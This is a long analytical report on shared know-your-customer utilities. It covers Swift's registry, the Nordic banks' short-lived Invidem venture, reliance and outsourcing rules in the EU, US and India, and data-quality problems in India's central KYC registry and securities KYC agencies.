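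In March 2018, the Basel Committee, the payments committee, FATF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, jointly welcomed the Wolfsberg questionnaire in BIS's *BCBS, CPMI, FATF and FSB welcome industry initiative facilitating correspondent banking* (2018). A longer copy of the statement on riskcompliance.biz (2018) describes the questionnaire as part of an effort to have KYC utilities recognised as an effective and efficient tool. The endorsement did not accredit Swift's registry or any other.

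By November 2018, large banks had committed to using the questionnaire by the end of 2019 (FSB 2018). In May 2019, the industry was still introducing it (FSB 2019). The technical measures the payments committee had recommended were generally available by then, but banks and authorities still had work to do before those measures were fully in use.

Correspondent banking continued to shrink as the registry gained members. The number of active correspondents fell by 4.1% in 2017 and 3.4% in 2018. Between 2011 and 2018, the Caribbean lost about 32% of its correspondent relationships and Melanesia about 43%. These figures don't establish whether the registry slowed the decline or contributed to the slightly smaller fall in 2018. In an FSB survey of more than 300 banks, correspondents blamed a lack of profit for only about a fifth of the relationships they had ended. Cheaper paperwork might have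 saved some of those, but it could do little for a bank whose correspondent had decided that its country was too risky. The payments committee had cautioned in 2016 that utilities and its other technical proposals would not immediately help banks regain access they had already lost.

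## Why the Nordic banks built a joint utility and then closed it

Unlike Swift's registry, the Nordic utility was meant to gather customer information itself as well as check it. The banks announced the plan in 2018, named the company Invidem in 2020 and launched it commercially in September 2021.

The banks' announcements, a report by Denmark's financial regulator and the trade press cover Invidem only up to April 2022, and none mentions a decision to close it. The closure, its date and the owners' reasons still need confirming from later records, such as the banks' annual reports or the Swedish company register. The earlier evidence makes some explanations more plausible than others but does not establish why the company failed.

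### From the plan to the first outside client

On 31 May 2018, DNB, Danske Bank, Handelsbanken, Nordea and SEB said they would explore a shared KYC service for large and midsize Nordic companies. According to Nordea's *Nordic banks to explore common KYC joint venture* (2018), the five banks would own and control the joint venture, which would also serve third parties, and they expected to set it up in the second half of that year. A Nordea spokesperson said in GTR's *Nordic banks join forces to create KYC utility* that the aim was "a single point of entry", with faster onboarding and better customer data.

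The banks were under pressure over money laundering at the time. PYMNTS's *Nordic Banks Collaborate To Improve AML, KYC*, citing the Financial Times, said that regulators had criticised some of them for weak preventive controls. The scandal over Danske Bank's Estonian branch grew during 2018, and in 2020 Swedbank paid Sweden's regulator 4 billion kronor over deficiencies in its Baltic controls (Coyle, 2025, *Swedbank sees SEC probe dropped, but two US AML-linked investigations remain*). The law firm Willkie's *Nordic banks collaborate to offer KYC services* (2019) called the joint venture largely a response to such cases. The banks' 2018 announcement also mentioned financial crime, but gave at least as much space to the time that they and their customers were losing to paperwork.

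Swedbank was not part of the original group but had joined by 17 May 2019, when the six banks notified the European Commission of the venture. The Commission cleared it on 13 June under a simplified procedure (European Commission, *Case M.8934*, 2019). The formal review took 27 days, so it accounts for little of the delay since 2018. The banks may have spent some of the earlier months in preliminary talks with the Commission, which are common in merger cases.

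On 5 July 2019 the banks announced that they had established the company and were preparing for a commercial launch in 2020. That date was ambitious, given that the banks had worked on a common standard but had only "explored alternatives" for the digital system, as interim chief executive Fredrik Millde said in the Nordea announcement. The company, formed as Nordic KYC Utility AB, announced the name Invidem in January 2020, according to PostTrade 360's *Nordic KYC utility names tech suppliers*. Marit Bø Bornstein became chief executive in March. Later that year, while the six founding banks were piloting the service, the company postponed its launch to the first half of 2021.

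Invidem missed that date as well. Pincovski (2021) reported the launch on 3 September 2021, more than three years after the original announcement. Bornstein admitted in RegTech Analyst's *Invidem launches KYC services in the Nordics* that getting there "has not been easy". Vixio's *KYC Utilities* (2022) described early 2021 as the original launch window, but the banks had first promised 2020, so the delay was longer than that description suggests.

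The owners were Invidem's first users. Constantinovici (2022) reported its first client from outside the group on 19 April 2022, about seven and a half months after the launch, in *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics*. One outside client is a slow start for a company that meant to serve the whole market, although banks take a long time to approve a new supplier. It would be more useful to know how many corporate files Invidem had completed by then, and how many of its six owners were using them instead of their own.

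### What Invidem collected and what the banks kept

Invidem planned to add smaller companies later, but large ones had the most to gain. A survey by Swift and EuroFinance, which BIIA cites, found that KYC requests occupied as many as three full-time employees at some companies. *Project AML/TEK*, an undated report that Denmark's financial regulator (the Danish FSA) seems to have written in late 2020 or early 2021, mentions larger companies with between ten and a hundred people keeping KYC data up to date for their banks and other financial counterparties. Those were probably extreme cases, but even three full-time employees are a considerable cost.

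Suppose a Norwegian shipping group has subsidiaries in Denmark and Sweden, and accounts at DNB, Danske Bank and SEB. With Invidem, it would enter its details once for all three banks, in a format based on a common standard of more than 200 data points. Invidem would add information from company registers and stock exchanges, then compare it with the group's entries.

Two outside suppliers provided much of the technology. iMeta supplied the core system, and Encompass gathered the data. According to a press release carried by FF News, Encompass's software could map a company's ownership, find its beneficial owners and screen the people and companies involved. This could save a bank a lot of work on the shipping group, whose owners might hold their shares through several other companies.

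If the Danish register still listed a director who had left, Invidem would notice the mismatch and have to find out whether the group or the register was wrong. The Danish FSA understood that requests to correct the register went by email, which could make them slow. Invidem also had to repeat its checks as the group changed, and Bornstein said in The Paypers' *Advancing modern financial crime prevention with KYC utilities* that customers would still face periodic reviews.

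Each bank would need the group's consent to open the group's file. The bank would then add whatever the file lacked and assess the risk. Bornstein said data protection and competition law limited what Invidem could handle, and described its role as "just presenting facts about a company".

The Danish FSA thought Invidem's data might also reveal patterns that no single bank could see, because the files would come from customers of many banks. They might show that the same person owned several apparently unrelated companies, or that one company was opening accounts at several banks at once. But sharing such patterns would have raised further legal questions, and Invidem's service did not include it. The banks were therefore paying mainly to save labour, and had to look elsewhere for warnings about suspicious customers.

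A match with a public register also had limited value. Companies enter their own details in Denmark's business register, and officials check only some of the entries manually. The Danish FSA therefore let banks rely on the register without further evidence only for low-risk customers. Invidem told the regulator that the Danish register was among the most credible it used, but that it still found mistakes there. Riskier companies would have to provide more evidence, such as articles of association or proof of shareholdings, and each bank would have to request anything missing from Invidem's standard file.

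Invidem planned to earn money by selling verified files. Other Nordic banks could buy them from the start, and Bornstein hoped to sell later to insurers, law firms and other businesses that need KYC data. She also considered covering banks' private banking customers. A new buyer could help spread the cost of a file only if it shared customers with existing buyers. A small Finnish bank that served mostly local firms would have found few of its customers in a collection built around large Nordic groups.

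### What the company and its owners said

Before the closure, Invidem publicly explained why its work was difficult, but the owners may have closed it for other reasons. Bornstein told The Paypers that people underestimated the complexity of KYC utilities. She said that some dependencies between parts of the work emerged very late and that countries interpreted the rules differently. Invidem had also needed time to deal with this complexity, she said, even though its founders had agreed on a Nordic standard.

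The dates support her account of the delays. Invidem was still signing its main technology suppliers in 2020, the year it had first intended to launch, and it then missed a second target. It did eventually launch, but these difficulties could have contributed to its closure if they made the service too expensive to run or left the banks with too much extra work.

Bornstein also listed the founders' "strong commitment" among Invidem's strengths. But as chief executive of a company that needed new clients, she had an incentive to say so, and the banks could have changed their minds later. The banks' annual reports would be better evidence, especially if they recorded a loss on the investment or explained a decision to stop funding Invidem.

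### What the press and former staff said

In March 2022, Vixio published the most informative post-launch article on Invidem. Millde, who had run the company before Bornstein, told Vixio that the system was working well. Invidem declined to comment, citing commercial privacy. Millde's view counts against the platform having simply failed on launch. But he had stopped running the company about eighteen months before the launch, and a system can work well technically without saving its users enough money.

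The article said that most KYC utilities fail because of cost, but it did not predict that Invidem would close. It cited Singapore, where the authorities abandoned a similar project in 2018 after concluding that it would cost banks more than it saved. Invidem may have failed for the same reason, but the Singapore case is not evidence of Invidem's actual costs.

BIIA reported in 2020 that the consultancy McKinsey blamed earlier failures more broadly on weak commitment and oversight by banks, overly ambitious designs and concerns about privacy. Invidem seemed to have avoided most of these problems. Six banks had invested equal shares, the service left risk assessment to its users, and it let companies control who saw their data. It was ambitious mainly in covering four countries from the start. Invidem still closed, so joint ownership and a modest list of tasks were not enough to make a utility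 last.

### What the dates, staffing and design suggest

Differences between the four countries' rules could have caused trouble throughout Invidem's life. EU law provides a common base, but countries may add stricter requirements. The Danish FSA noted that the four countries had defined beneficial owners and parent companies differently. For a group like the Norwegian shipping company, banks in two countries might therefore need different ownership charts for the same subsidiaries. The regulator suggested that the shared file might have to be a "minimum package", to which some banks would add whatever their home country required.

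The six banks' own procedures also varied, and agreeing on a common standard did not oblige the banks to redesign their internal reviews. If DNB accepted Invidem's ownership chart while SEB's staff drew their own from the same documents, both banks would be paying for Invidem's chart, but only DNB would save work.

These differences explain the delays better than they explain the closure. The banks knew about them from the beginning, agreed on a common standard and still launched. Showing that the differences caused the closure would require evidence of how much information each bank still asked for after opening an Invidem file. If the banks asked for nearly as much as they had before Invidem, the shared standard had failed at its main task.

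Cost is another possible reason, and Invidem's staffing gives a rough idea of its wage bill. Bornstein put the workforce at about 40. The Danish FSA reported that in November 2019 banks in Denmark had 4,300 people doing mainly anti-money-laundering and compliance work, at an annual wage cost of about 3.4 billion, presumably in Danish kroner, or roughly 790,000 kroner each. At that average, Invidem's staff would have cost about 32 million kroner a year, or a little over 5 million for each owner.

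To cover that wage bill, Invidem had to save each owner the work of about seven employees, which seems achievable for banks of this size. Wages alone therefore seem a weak explanation for the closure. But the estimate leaves out the suppliers' fees, the cost of building the platform and what six banks spent connecting it to their own systems. It also assumes that the banks would do fewer checks themselves once Invidem was doing them. If they didn't, even a cheap utility would have added to their costs.

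Invidem's annual accounts, which Swedish limited companies have to file, could narrow this down. They should show its revenue, its losses and any new money from shareholders. But most of the revenue may have come from the six owners, and when a bank pays its own subsidiary for files, it can be hard to separate funding the company from buying a service. Sales to outsiders would be a much better test of demand. Invidem's first outside client arrived only in April 2022, so it cannot have earned anything from such sales in 2021 and probably earned little in 2022.

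The owners may also have lost interest. The pressure to act on money laundering was greatest around the time they founded the company, while the savings depended on years of further work. Joint control usually lets each owner block major decisions, so a dispute over the budget or the next stage could have stalled the company even if most owners wanted to continue. The record up to April 2022 contains no evidence of such a dispute.

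Five of Invidem's six owners, together with the Finnish group OP, also owned P27, a company that was building a payment system for the Nordic countries. In 2023 P27 withdrew its application for a clearing licence and said that its vision had been "too ambitious and complex". P27 had a far larger task than Invidem, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that several of the same banks were willing to back a regional project and later retreat from it.

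The banks' interest in sharing information seems to have outlasted these projects. *Delning av kunduppgifter mellan banker i syfte att motverka ekonomisk brottslighet*, a 2025 report by the Swedish data protection authority (IMY), describes a project with SEB, Swedbank, Handelsbanken and Nordea. The four banks wanted to know whether the law would let them flag customers in a common system when they saw a raised risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or fraud. Such a system would share the kind of judgement that Invidem had left to each bank. Bornstein had warned in 2020 that a company wrongly labelled "a bad guy" might never find a bank. The later project doesn't show whether the banks had found Invidem's factual files disappointing.

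The best-supported explanation is probably that Invidem saved its owners too little work to justify continuing. The banks still had to supplement its files and judge the risk themselves, and outside clients were slow to join and share the cost. This is an inference from Invidem's design and its first months in business. Accounts showing large savings at the banks in even a single year, or evidence of a dispute between the owners, could overturn it.

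### Staff, technology and customer files

It is also unknown what happened to Invidem's 40 or so employees. Some had specialist KYC skills that the owner banks could have used, but the banks may not have hired them.

The technology would have been easier to break up. Encompass and iMeta were independent suppliers, so closing Invidem would not have ended their products. The software connecting those products, and any rights Invidem held in it, would have needed a new owner. The common data standard was perhaps the easiest part to keep, because the six banks had agreed on it before the platform existed and each could have kept using it in its own forms.

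The customer files were more sensitive because they could include identity details of directors and owners. A bank that had used a file to meet its legal duties would have had to keep its own record of the information even after Invidem closed. Under EU data protection law, Invidem could keep personal data only as long as it had a lawful purpose for it, so it would have had to delete the data in its central copies or find a lawful basis for transferring it. Companies that had relied on Invidem to keep their banks informed would also have needed notice of the closing date, because after that they would have to send every change of director or owner to each bank themselves.

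## Why banks repeated checks that others had made

A bank that accepts another institution's check usually remains responsible if the check is wrong. FATF's Recommendation 17, the international standard on reliance, sets this rule and attaches conditions to it. According to *FATF 40 Recommendations*, a commercial guide from The Art of Service, the bank must obtain the information immediately and make sure that the third party will provide the records on request, and a supervisor must oversee the third party. Even when these conditions are met, if the third party accepted a forged passport, the relying bank has to explain this to its own supervisor.

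### Reliance and outsourcing

Recommendation 17 does not cover outsourcing, according to the interpretive note in *Recommendation 17*, published by CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart. Reliance and outsourcing differ mainly in whose procedures apply. If the tile maker's local bank in Porto has already checked the company for its own purposes and the trade bank uses the result, the trade bank is relying on the local bank. If the trade bank pays a contractor to check the company according to the trade bank's instructions, it is outsourcing.

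A shared utility does not fit easily into the rules on reliance. FATF expects the third party a bank relies on to have due diligence duties of its own, and a company such as Swift or Invidem, which reviews files but opens no accounts, would normally have none. A bank could treat the utility as a contractor or use its file as one source for the bank's own check, but the bank remains responsible either way.

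According to British guidance from JMLSG (2025), a group of financial trade associations, a firm may have a contractor carry out due diligence only if their agreement keeps the firm liable for any failure.

The European Union's Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027, treats a contractor that checks customers for a bank as part of the bank. The bank must notify its supervisor before the contractor starts, inspect the contractor's work regularly and be able to explain the reasoning behind it. The bank must also decide for itself what risk a customer poses and whether to accept them. Under these rules, a bank that outsourced its checks to a company like Invidem would not have to collect facts itself, but would need some of its own staff to supervise the contractor.

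The regulation also lets a bank rely on another regulated firm's checks of a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. The two firms need a written agreement, unless they belong to the same group, and the firm that did the check must hand over the information and documents within five working days. The relying bank remains ultimately responsible. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority has until 10 July 2027 to issue guidelines on reliance, including how supervisors should approach it. Banks may care about those guidelines as much as the regulation, because they need to know how a supervisor will react when a check that looked reasonable proves wrong.

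American law is more generous. A US bank must have a written programme for verifying who its customers are, and may let another financial institution carry out parts of it for customers they share. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the government's online edition of the rule, lists three conditions:

- The reliance must be reasonable under the circumstances.
- The other institution must have a federal regulator and a legal duty to run a programme against money laundering.
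- The other institution must sign a contract to certify every year that it has put that programme in place and will perform the agreed checks.

The rule is usually read to mean that a bank that meets all three conditions is not responsible for the other institution's failure, although this is not explicit in the rule. The provision covers only identification, so the bank still has to monitor the account. It also excludes institutions without a federal regulator, so the New York correspondent, for example, could not use it to rely on Swift's review of the Tbilisi bank.

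### Rule 9 and its exceptions

India goes further than the EU or the United States because Rule 9 of its record-keeping rules requires institutions to reuse a customer's existing record. In the older version on the Department of Revenue's website, this duty applied only when a customer supplied a KYC Identifier, and three exceptions let the institution ask for documents again. The Ministry of Finance's *Prevention of Money-laundering (Maintenance of Records) Amendment Rules, 2024* (2024) extended the duty to customers who do not supply one, but also increased the number of exceptions to four.

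| Exception | Straightforward use | How a cautious bank could stretch it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's information has changed | The teacher has moved to Pune | The bank treats a different spelling of her name as a change and asks for every document again |
| The record is incomplete or does not meet current rules | The scan of her licence is missing | The bank treats an empty optional field as a gap |
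| A downloaded document has expired | Her passport ran out last year | The bank asks for a new passport, a new photograph and proof of address |
| The bank considers it necessary in order to verify identity or address, perform enhanced due diligence or build a risk profile | The bank suspects that someone else is using her record | The bank decides that it needs fresh documents from every new customer |

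RBI's Directions encourage some of this caution. If a document has expired by the time a bank updates a customer's record, the bank must repeat the process it uses for new customers. It must do the same when a company's information has changed, so one new director could trigger the whole process again. The rules are lighter for an individual who has only moved house. The bank can accept her declaration and confirm the address within two months, for example by letter, though its own policy may require a document as well.

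The exception for necessary checks is the hardest to enforce, because it depends on what the bank "considers" necessary. The ministry's version requires checks of identity and address under this exception to follow the regulator's guidelines. RBI's Directions repeat the exception but do not add a test there for deciding when a check is necessary.

The reference to a risk profile widens the exception further, because a bank has to assess every customer's risk. Another part of Rule 9, which the 2024 amendment did not change, lets institutions use registry records only to verify identity or address. A bank that wants to know the teacher's income for its risk assessment therefore has to ask her. If it is already requesting a payslip, asking for her driving licence too adds little work for the bank.

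Rule 9 requires a bank to review its due diligence, including the customer's identity, when it suspects money laundering or doubts the information it already has.

The rules were also unclear about who was responsible for a mistake. The older version of Rule 9 already made the institution that last verified or updated a record responsible for the authenticity of the customer's identity or address, but it also left "ultimate" responsibility with the relying institution. RBI presented its December 2025 amendment as a clarification, though its Directions still contain this conflict. Before the amendment, a careful compliance officer had good reason to plan for the stricter reading, under which the relying institution was responsible.

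Even under RBI's amendment, a bank must decide whether a downloaded record is current and complies with the law before accepting it without another check, and the bank could get this wrong.

### The incentive to check again

Repeating a check costs a bank little, while missing a criminal can bring a large penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that each repeat costs 20 and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing a penalty of 500,000. The expected saving is 50 per repeat, so the bank comes out 30 ahead on average, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 repeats prevent no penalty.

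Now suppose the law protects a bank that reasonably relied on someone else's check. If the bank is certain the protection will hold, repeating the check costs 20 and gains it nothing. But the bank may worry that a supervisor will later call its reliance unreasonable. The table shows how the bank's decision to repeat the check depends on its confidence in the protection.

| Chance that the protection holds | Expected penalty avoided by repeating | Gain or loss after the cost of 20 |
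|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | Gain of 30 |
| 50% | 25 | Gain of 5 |
| 60% | 20 | Zero |
| 90% | 5 | Loss of 15 |

With these figures, a bank stops repeating checks only when it is more than 60% confident that the legal protection will hold. Vague protection may therefore change very little, which supports the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures' 2016 request that supervisors state clearly how far banks could rely on utilities. Better checks by the first institution would also help, by making a repeat check less likely to prevent a penalty. If that chance fell below 1 in 25,000, repeating the check would cost more than it saved on average, even without legal protection.

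The bank's calculation leaves out the customer's time. If each repeat also takes customer time worth 40, the total cost is 60, more than the 50 the bank expects to gain. A repeat may still be worthwhile for society, because the penalty may be much smaller than the harm from the crime. If a missed criminal did 2 million worth of damage and the repeat had the same chance of preventing it, the expected benefit would be 200.

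Legal protection can also move the risk to another institution. In India, the institution that last updated a record now has a reason to check more carefully. If one thorough check costing 60 replaced five ordinary ones costing 100 in total, it would save money and might catch more forgeries. But the institution that paid for it would receive none of the savings at the other four.

### What the Reserve Bank of India punishes

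Indian banks have reason to fear RBI fines, several of which concern late uploads to the registry. RBI (2026) fined Central Bank of India 6.36 million rupees in March for uploading some customers' records late and for opening additional basic savings accounts for people who already had one. In June, RBI fined Canara Bank 4.18 million rupees for late uploads and for wrongly classifying some accounts as inactive, according to Prokerala's *RBI slaps Rs 41.80 lakh fine on Canara Bank* (2026). Because both penalties covered other mistakes too, they don't show how much RBI charges for a late upload alone. Also in June, RBI (2026) fined the Nabapalli Cooperative Bank 300,000 rupees, again citing late uploads.

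RBI also penalised banks for missing or weak checks. RBL Bank had failed to obtain a required identity document, according to Informist's *RBI imposes penalty of INR 6.14 mln on RBL Bank* (2024). Moneylife's *RBI Slaps Rs1.29 Crore Penalty on Kotak Mahindra Bank, IDFC First Bank* reported that IDFC First Bank had not done the necessary due diligence on some sole proprietors who opened current accounts. In another case, RBI penalised a bank for reactivating dormant accounts without collecting KYC documents.

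RBI also punishes failures that a second identity check would not prevent. In July 2026 it fined two lenders in the Muthoot group a total of 850,000 rupees for failing to periodically review customers' risk ratings and to have robust software to detect suspicious transactions (news agency IANS, *RBI Fines Muthoot Finance & Vehicle Arm for KYC Breach*, 2026).

RBI came closest to punishing needless repetition in its case against Yes Bank. It found that the bank had no system for using the KYC Identifier when it opened accounts. The penalty was 3.18 million rupees, according to News On AIR (2026). But a bank could install such a system, download every record and still ask customers for their papers by citing one of the exceptions. None of these orders, which are only a sample of RBI's penalties, fined a bank simply for asking a customer twice.

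RBL and Yes Bank were both penalized, one over a missing document and the other for failing to use the registry. A compliance officer can most easily avoid both charges by downloading the registry record and collecting the documents as well.

These are small fines for large banks. If Yes Bank had opened, say, a million accounts without using the registry, its penalty would have come to about 3 rupees per account. Bank directors probably worry more about penalties closer to the 4 billion kronor that Swedbank paid in Sweden. But that penalty was for deficient controls across Swedbank's Baltic business, and repeating another bank's passport check would have done little to fix them. Banks may therefore overestimate how much repeating identity checks protects them.

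In March 2025 the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told banks to stop calling customers repeatedly for KYC documents, which he described as an "avoidable inconvenience". Business Standard's *Avoid calling customers repeatedly to submit KYC docs* (2025) also reported his complaint that most banks and finance companies had not given their branches access to the central database. A clerk who cannot open the database has to ask for the customer's papers, regardless of the quality of the record or the law on liability.

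Soon after the speech, RBI fined HDFC Bank 7.5 million rupees for KYC lapses, as BasisPoint Insight's *RBI’s KYC Penalties* pointed out. Other banks could reasonably have paid more attention to the fine than to the speech.

### Different policies, products and dates

Repetition is much easier to avoid within a single bank. The RBI treats a full check by one branch as valid when the customer moves the account to another branch of the same bank, provided that the record is not due for an update. The teacher could move her savings account from Nagpur to Pune without proving her identity again. The two branches share one set of policies, and the same bank is responsible for both, though the Nagpur branch does not necessarily check a licence any better than a rival bank across the street.

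Banks often have good reasons to ask for different things. The US identification rule requires each bank to design its procedures around its own accounts, customers, size, location and methods of opening accounts. A bank that meets customers in person might comply by checking only a driving licence, while an online bank might comply by also comparing the customer's details with a credit agency's records.

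A new product can also require new evidence. If the teacher opens an account for a new tutoring business, RBI normally requires two documents that prove the business exists, such as a registration certificate and a tax return. Her personal record in the registry may contain neither. The bank is checking something that her savings bank had no reason to check, though she may feel that she is repeating KYC.

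Banks then update their records on different dates. In India they must do so at least every two years for high-risk customers, every eight years for medium-risk and every ten years for low-risk. A bank can set shorter intervals and also require a recent photograph or a visit to the branch.

Suppose the teacher opens accounts at three banks in 2026. Her savings bank rates her low risk, the car lender medium, and a third bank high because of an unusual business interest. If each bank contacts her only as often as required, she would hear from the savings bank in 2036, the lender in 2034, and the third bank every two years from 2028. That makes seven requests by the end of 2036, even if her details never change. In that case, each bank can accept a simple declaration by email or phone, but it must also make sure that the documents in its file meet current standards.

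A shared registry could reduce the paperwork at each update, but the three banks would still follow different schedules unless they agreed on the customer's risk. Because the ratings are confidential, the savings bank may never learn that another bank rates her high risk. Banks also repeat checks because the shared record is sometimes poor.

### When another check catches errors

Some repetition is useful because one bank can catch what another missed. Suppose 1,000 people apply for accounts under false identities, and the first bank's check misses 100. All 100 then apply to a second bank, whose check also misses one in ten. If the two banks' errors are unrelated, only 10 get past both.

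A repeat check catches far fewer people if the banks make the same mistakes. If 80 of the 100 people carry forged licences good enough to fool any officer, the other bank will miss all 80 when it examines the same licences. It catches 18 of the remaining 20, so 82 people get through instead of 10. The repeat check costs the same but catches only a fifth as many people.

India's Rule 9 requires banks to verify identity using "reliable and independent sources". The sources must be independent of the customer, but two banks' checks can still depend on the same source. If both banks consult a company register that lists the wrong director, both will probably record the error. Their checks are more independent when they use different evidence or methods. It also helps if the second bank's officer reaches a conclusion before seeing the first bank's result, because an officer who knows another bank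 has approved a customer may look less carefully.

Under the US rule, a bank can check a person without relying on identity documents by contacting the customer, comparing the details with a credit agency or public database, obtaining a financial statement or asking other financial institutions for a reference. The lack of any credit agency record for the supposed customer could expose a forged licence that two officers had accepted. A reference from the bank that accepted the forgery would be much less useful, since it would probably repeat that bank's mistake.

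India's rules include some checks of this kind. When a bank updates a customer's record, it must verify any tax number against the issuing authority's database. If the customer declares a new address, the bank can test the declaration by sending a letter or visiting, but not by rereading the form.

A bank that reuses a record must also confirm that the applicant is the person in it. Someone who had stolen the teacher's KYC Identifier might apply for a car loan in her name, and even with a perfect record, the lender would not detect the theft unless it compared the applicant with her photograph. The savings bank could not have done this in advance because it could not know who would later apply to the lender.

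Banks can also reserve extra checks for the riskiest cases. When a customer in India opens an account by video, the bank must audit the process before activating the account. The audit gives the bank another chance to catch an impostor without a second check on everyone who opens an account in person.

A bank could also limit the cost by rechecking a random sample of the records it downloaded. If it rechecked 5% of them, using a different method that cost 60 each time, it would spend an average of 3 per customer instead of 20. It would miss most individual false identities, but it would learn which institutions were uploading unreliable records. If it downloaded 10,000 records from one institution and found 5 false identities among the 500 it rechecked, it could expect about 100 in total. It could then check all of that institution's records more closely and continue to accept records from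 other institutions.

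## Errors, outdated records and control of the data

A bank can recheck a sample of records to find out which institutions upload unreliable ones, but correcting the errors often falls to an institution that did not make them. The customer may learn of an error only when a bank rejects her file.

India's registry offers the best-documented examples. In July 2026, Upadhyay and Manikandan of Reuters reported that duplicates and missing details kept institutions from using it widely. They also wrote that RBI did not accept the registry's records. This is hard to reconcile with RBI's June 2025 circular, which told banks to download those records, so the reporters may have been describing what banks did in practice.

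### Errors at upload

A clerk can mistype a birth date, attach a husband's licence to his wife's record or upload an unreadable passport scan. The registry's software catches some of these mistakes. According to CERSAI, the software checks the format of tax numbers and filters out junk entries in fields such as the mother's name and the email address. Institutions must scan original documents at 150–200 dots per inch.

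The size limits make legible scans harder to produce. One person's whole record can be at most 350 kilobytes, including up to 100 for the photograph. A bank that has to fit scans of a passport and a utility bill into the remaining 250 may compress them until the small print blurs.

A wrong but plausible birth date would probably pass all these tests. The second bank's officer is likely to notice it first, by comparing the typed date with the scanned licence. CERSAI holds institutions responsible for the completeness, correctness, authenticity and legibility of what they upload, so in principle the first bank should bear the burden of a correction. In practice, the second bank spends time on the query and the customer takes her licence to a branch again. The first bank faces little risk of a penalty, since RBI's recent fines over uploads were for lateness, which is easier to prove than carelessness.

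Upadhyay and Manikandan write that each record in the rebuilt registry will carry a score for the accuracy of its data and show whether an institution has verified it. A bank could then accept high-scoring records and examine the others. The score would mean little if it mainly rewarded complete forms, because a forger can fill in every field. According to Infinity Compliance's *CKYC Registry 2.0 to go live with DigiLocker integration by Feb-end*, the upgrade includes links to the government's databases of tax numbers, driving licences and Aadhaar. These links would give the score a firmer basis.

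### Duplicates and merged records

According to HyperVerge's *CKYCRR*, a guide from a company that sells identity checks, duplicates usually arise when an institution searches on a single field, finds nothing, collects new documents and creates a second record.

Some institutions complained that a search of the registry had returned nothing, but that uploading the customer as new then produced a confirmed match. By then they had already collected the documents. In response, CERSAI advised institutions in December 2025 to search on several identifiers, according to *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars*, whose summaries of CERSAI's notices are AI-generated.

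In April 2026, CERSAI told institutions to search by mobile number, tax number and several kinds of identity document before uploading anyone as new. One recommended search combines the last four digits of the Aadhaar number with name, birth date and gender. Searching in more ways finds more genuine matches but also raises the chance of matching the wrong person.

Suppose 100,000 women share a common name, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 20,000 days, or about 55 years. Of the roughly 5 billion possible pairs, about 250,000 would share a birth date, and about 25 of those would also share the last four digits. The number would be higher if many of the women did not know their birthdays and gave 1 January instead.

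A clerk could catch most of these false matches, because the search also returns a photograph and the father's name. An automated system that did not check either might attach one woman's documents to another's record. None of the 20 notices in the index describes this error, so it is unclear how often it happens.

A duplicate record mostly wastes time. If a customer had two records and reported a new address, the bank might update only one, and nobody might notice until a later search returned both. Merging two people's records can do more harm, because one person's change of address would overwrite the other's, and a lender might compare an applicant with the wrong photograph. The victim may find out only when she receives a notice about an account she never opened.

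Infinity Compliance reported that institutions would be able to report, deactivate and merge duplicates in the upgraded registry. An institution that does this will take on the work of correcting records that others created. It will also need to be sure that both records belong to the same person, since merging two people's records would be a more serious error than leaving a duplicate.

### Changes that do not reach every copy

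The registry can pass on a change only after an institution reports it, and it notifies only the institutions linked to the record. According to *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars*, an institution becomes linked when it uploads or downloads the record. Suppose the teacher also has an account from 2010 at a bank that has never done so. That bank will not learn of her move to Pune unless she tells it, though she may reasonably assume that the registry already has. One of CERSAI's April 2026 notices concerned such older accounts, which remained a substantial problem even though the registry held about 1.12 billion records.

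A linked bank can also miss the change, because CERSAI lists other institutions' changes in an "Unsolicited Updates" report that each institution has to collect. If the teacher's savings bank doesn't read the report, it will send her next card to her old address even though the registry has the new one. The bank could correct its file in minutes, but it may not learn of the error until she complains that the card never arrived.

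Every institution also needs to know when a customer has died. In December 2025 CERSAI began letting institutions flag a dead customer's record by supplying the date and documentary evidence of the death. All linked institutions receive a notice, and nobody can download the record afterwards. This makes it harder for a thief to open an account in a dead person's name, but a mistaken flag would stop every institution from downloading a living customer's record.

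Since 9 May 2025, the registry has sent a one-time code to the customer's registered mobile number before releasing an individual's record, so a wrong number is among the most damaging errors a record can contain. CERSAI warned institutions in July 2025 not to change a number unless they were satisfied that it belonged to the customer. In an April 2026 notice, it complained that some were still changing numbers without consent, according to secmarkupdates' *CKYC circular on Modification of Customer Information (Mobile Number)* (2026), a compliance mailing list's summary.

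Once a customer's number has been replaced, whoever holds the new number can approve a download in her place. She may also miss the alert about the change, because alerts go mainly to the registered number. CERSAI said the practice facilitates identity fraud and told institutions to instruct their staff. The summary names no institution and mentions no penalty.

### Separate agencies for securities investors

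Private companies called KYC Registration Agencies (KRAs) keep a second set of shared records on investors in India's securities market. The market's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), created the rules for them in 2011, five years before the central registry opened. A broker or fund company does the first check and uploads the client's record to one of the agencies. TaxTMI's *Functions and obligations of the KRA* explains that the agencies must connect their systems so that each can tell whether another holds a client's documents.

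In April 2022, SEBI (2022) told the KRAs to check these records against outside sources. They had to verify Aadhaar numbers with the authority that issues them and tax numbers against the tax department's database. They also had to confirm email addresses and phone numbers with a one-time code unless these were already linked to Aadhaar. Clients whose records failed could not trade until they corrected them. The checks were due to begin on 1 July 2022, but SEBI postponed them twice, the second time at the KRAs' request, and settled on 1 November.

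The KRAs initially validated only records based on Aadhaar and stored the rest. In August 2023 SEBI extended the checks to clients who had used other documents, allowing 90 days from 1 September, according to Taxmann's *SEBI Streamlines the KYC Process and Simplifies Risk Management Framework for KRAs* (2023). SEBI also let new clients trade as soon as their broker finished its own check.

### Accounts on hold

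From 1 April 2024, an investor's KYC record went "on hold" if a message to her registered email or phone could not be delivered, according to *Revised KYC Process* by CAMS, one of the KRAs' corporate groups. She could then make no financial or non-financial transactions in mutual funds, so an old email address could cut her off from her money. She might learn of the hold only when a fund refused her order, since any warning sent to the same address would also have failed.

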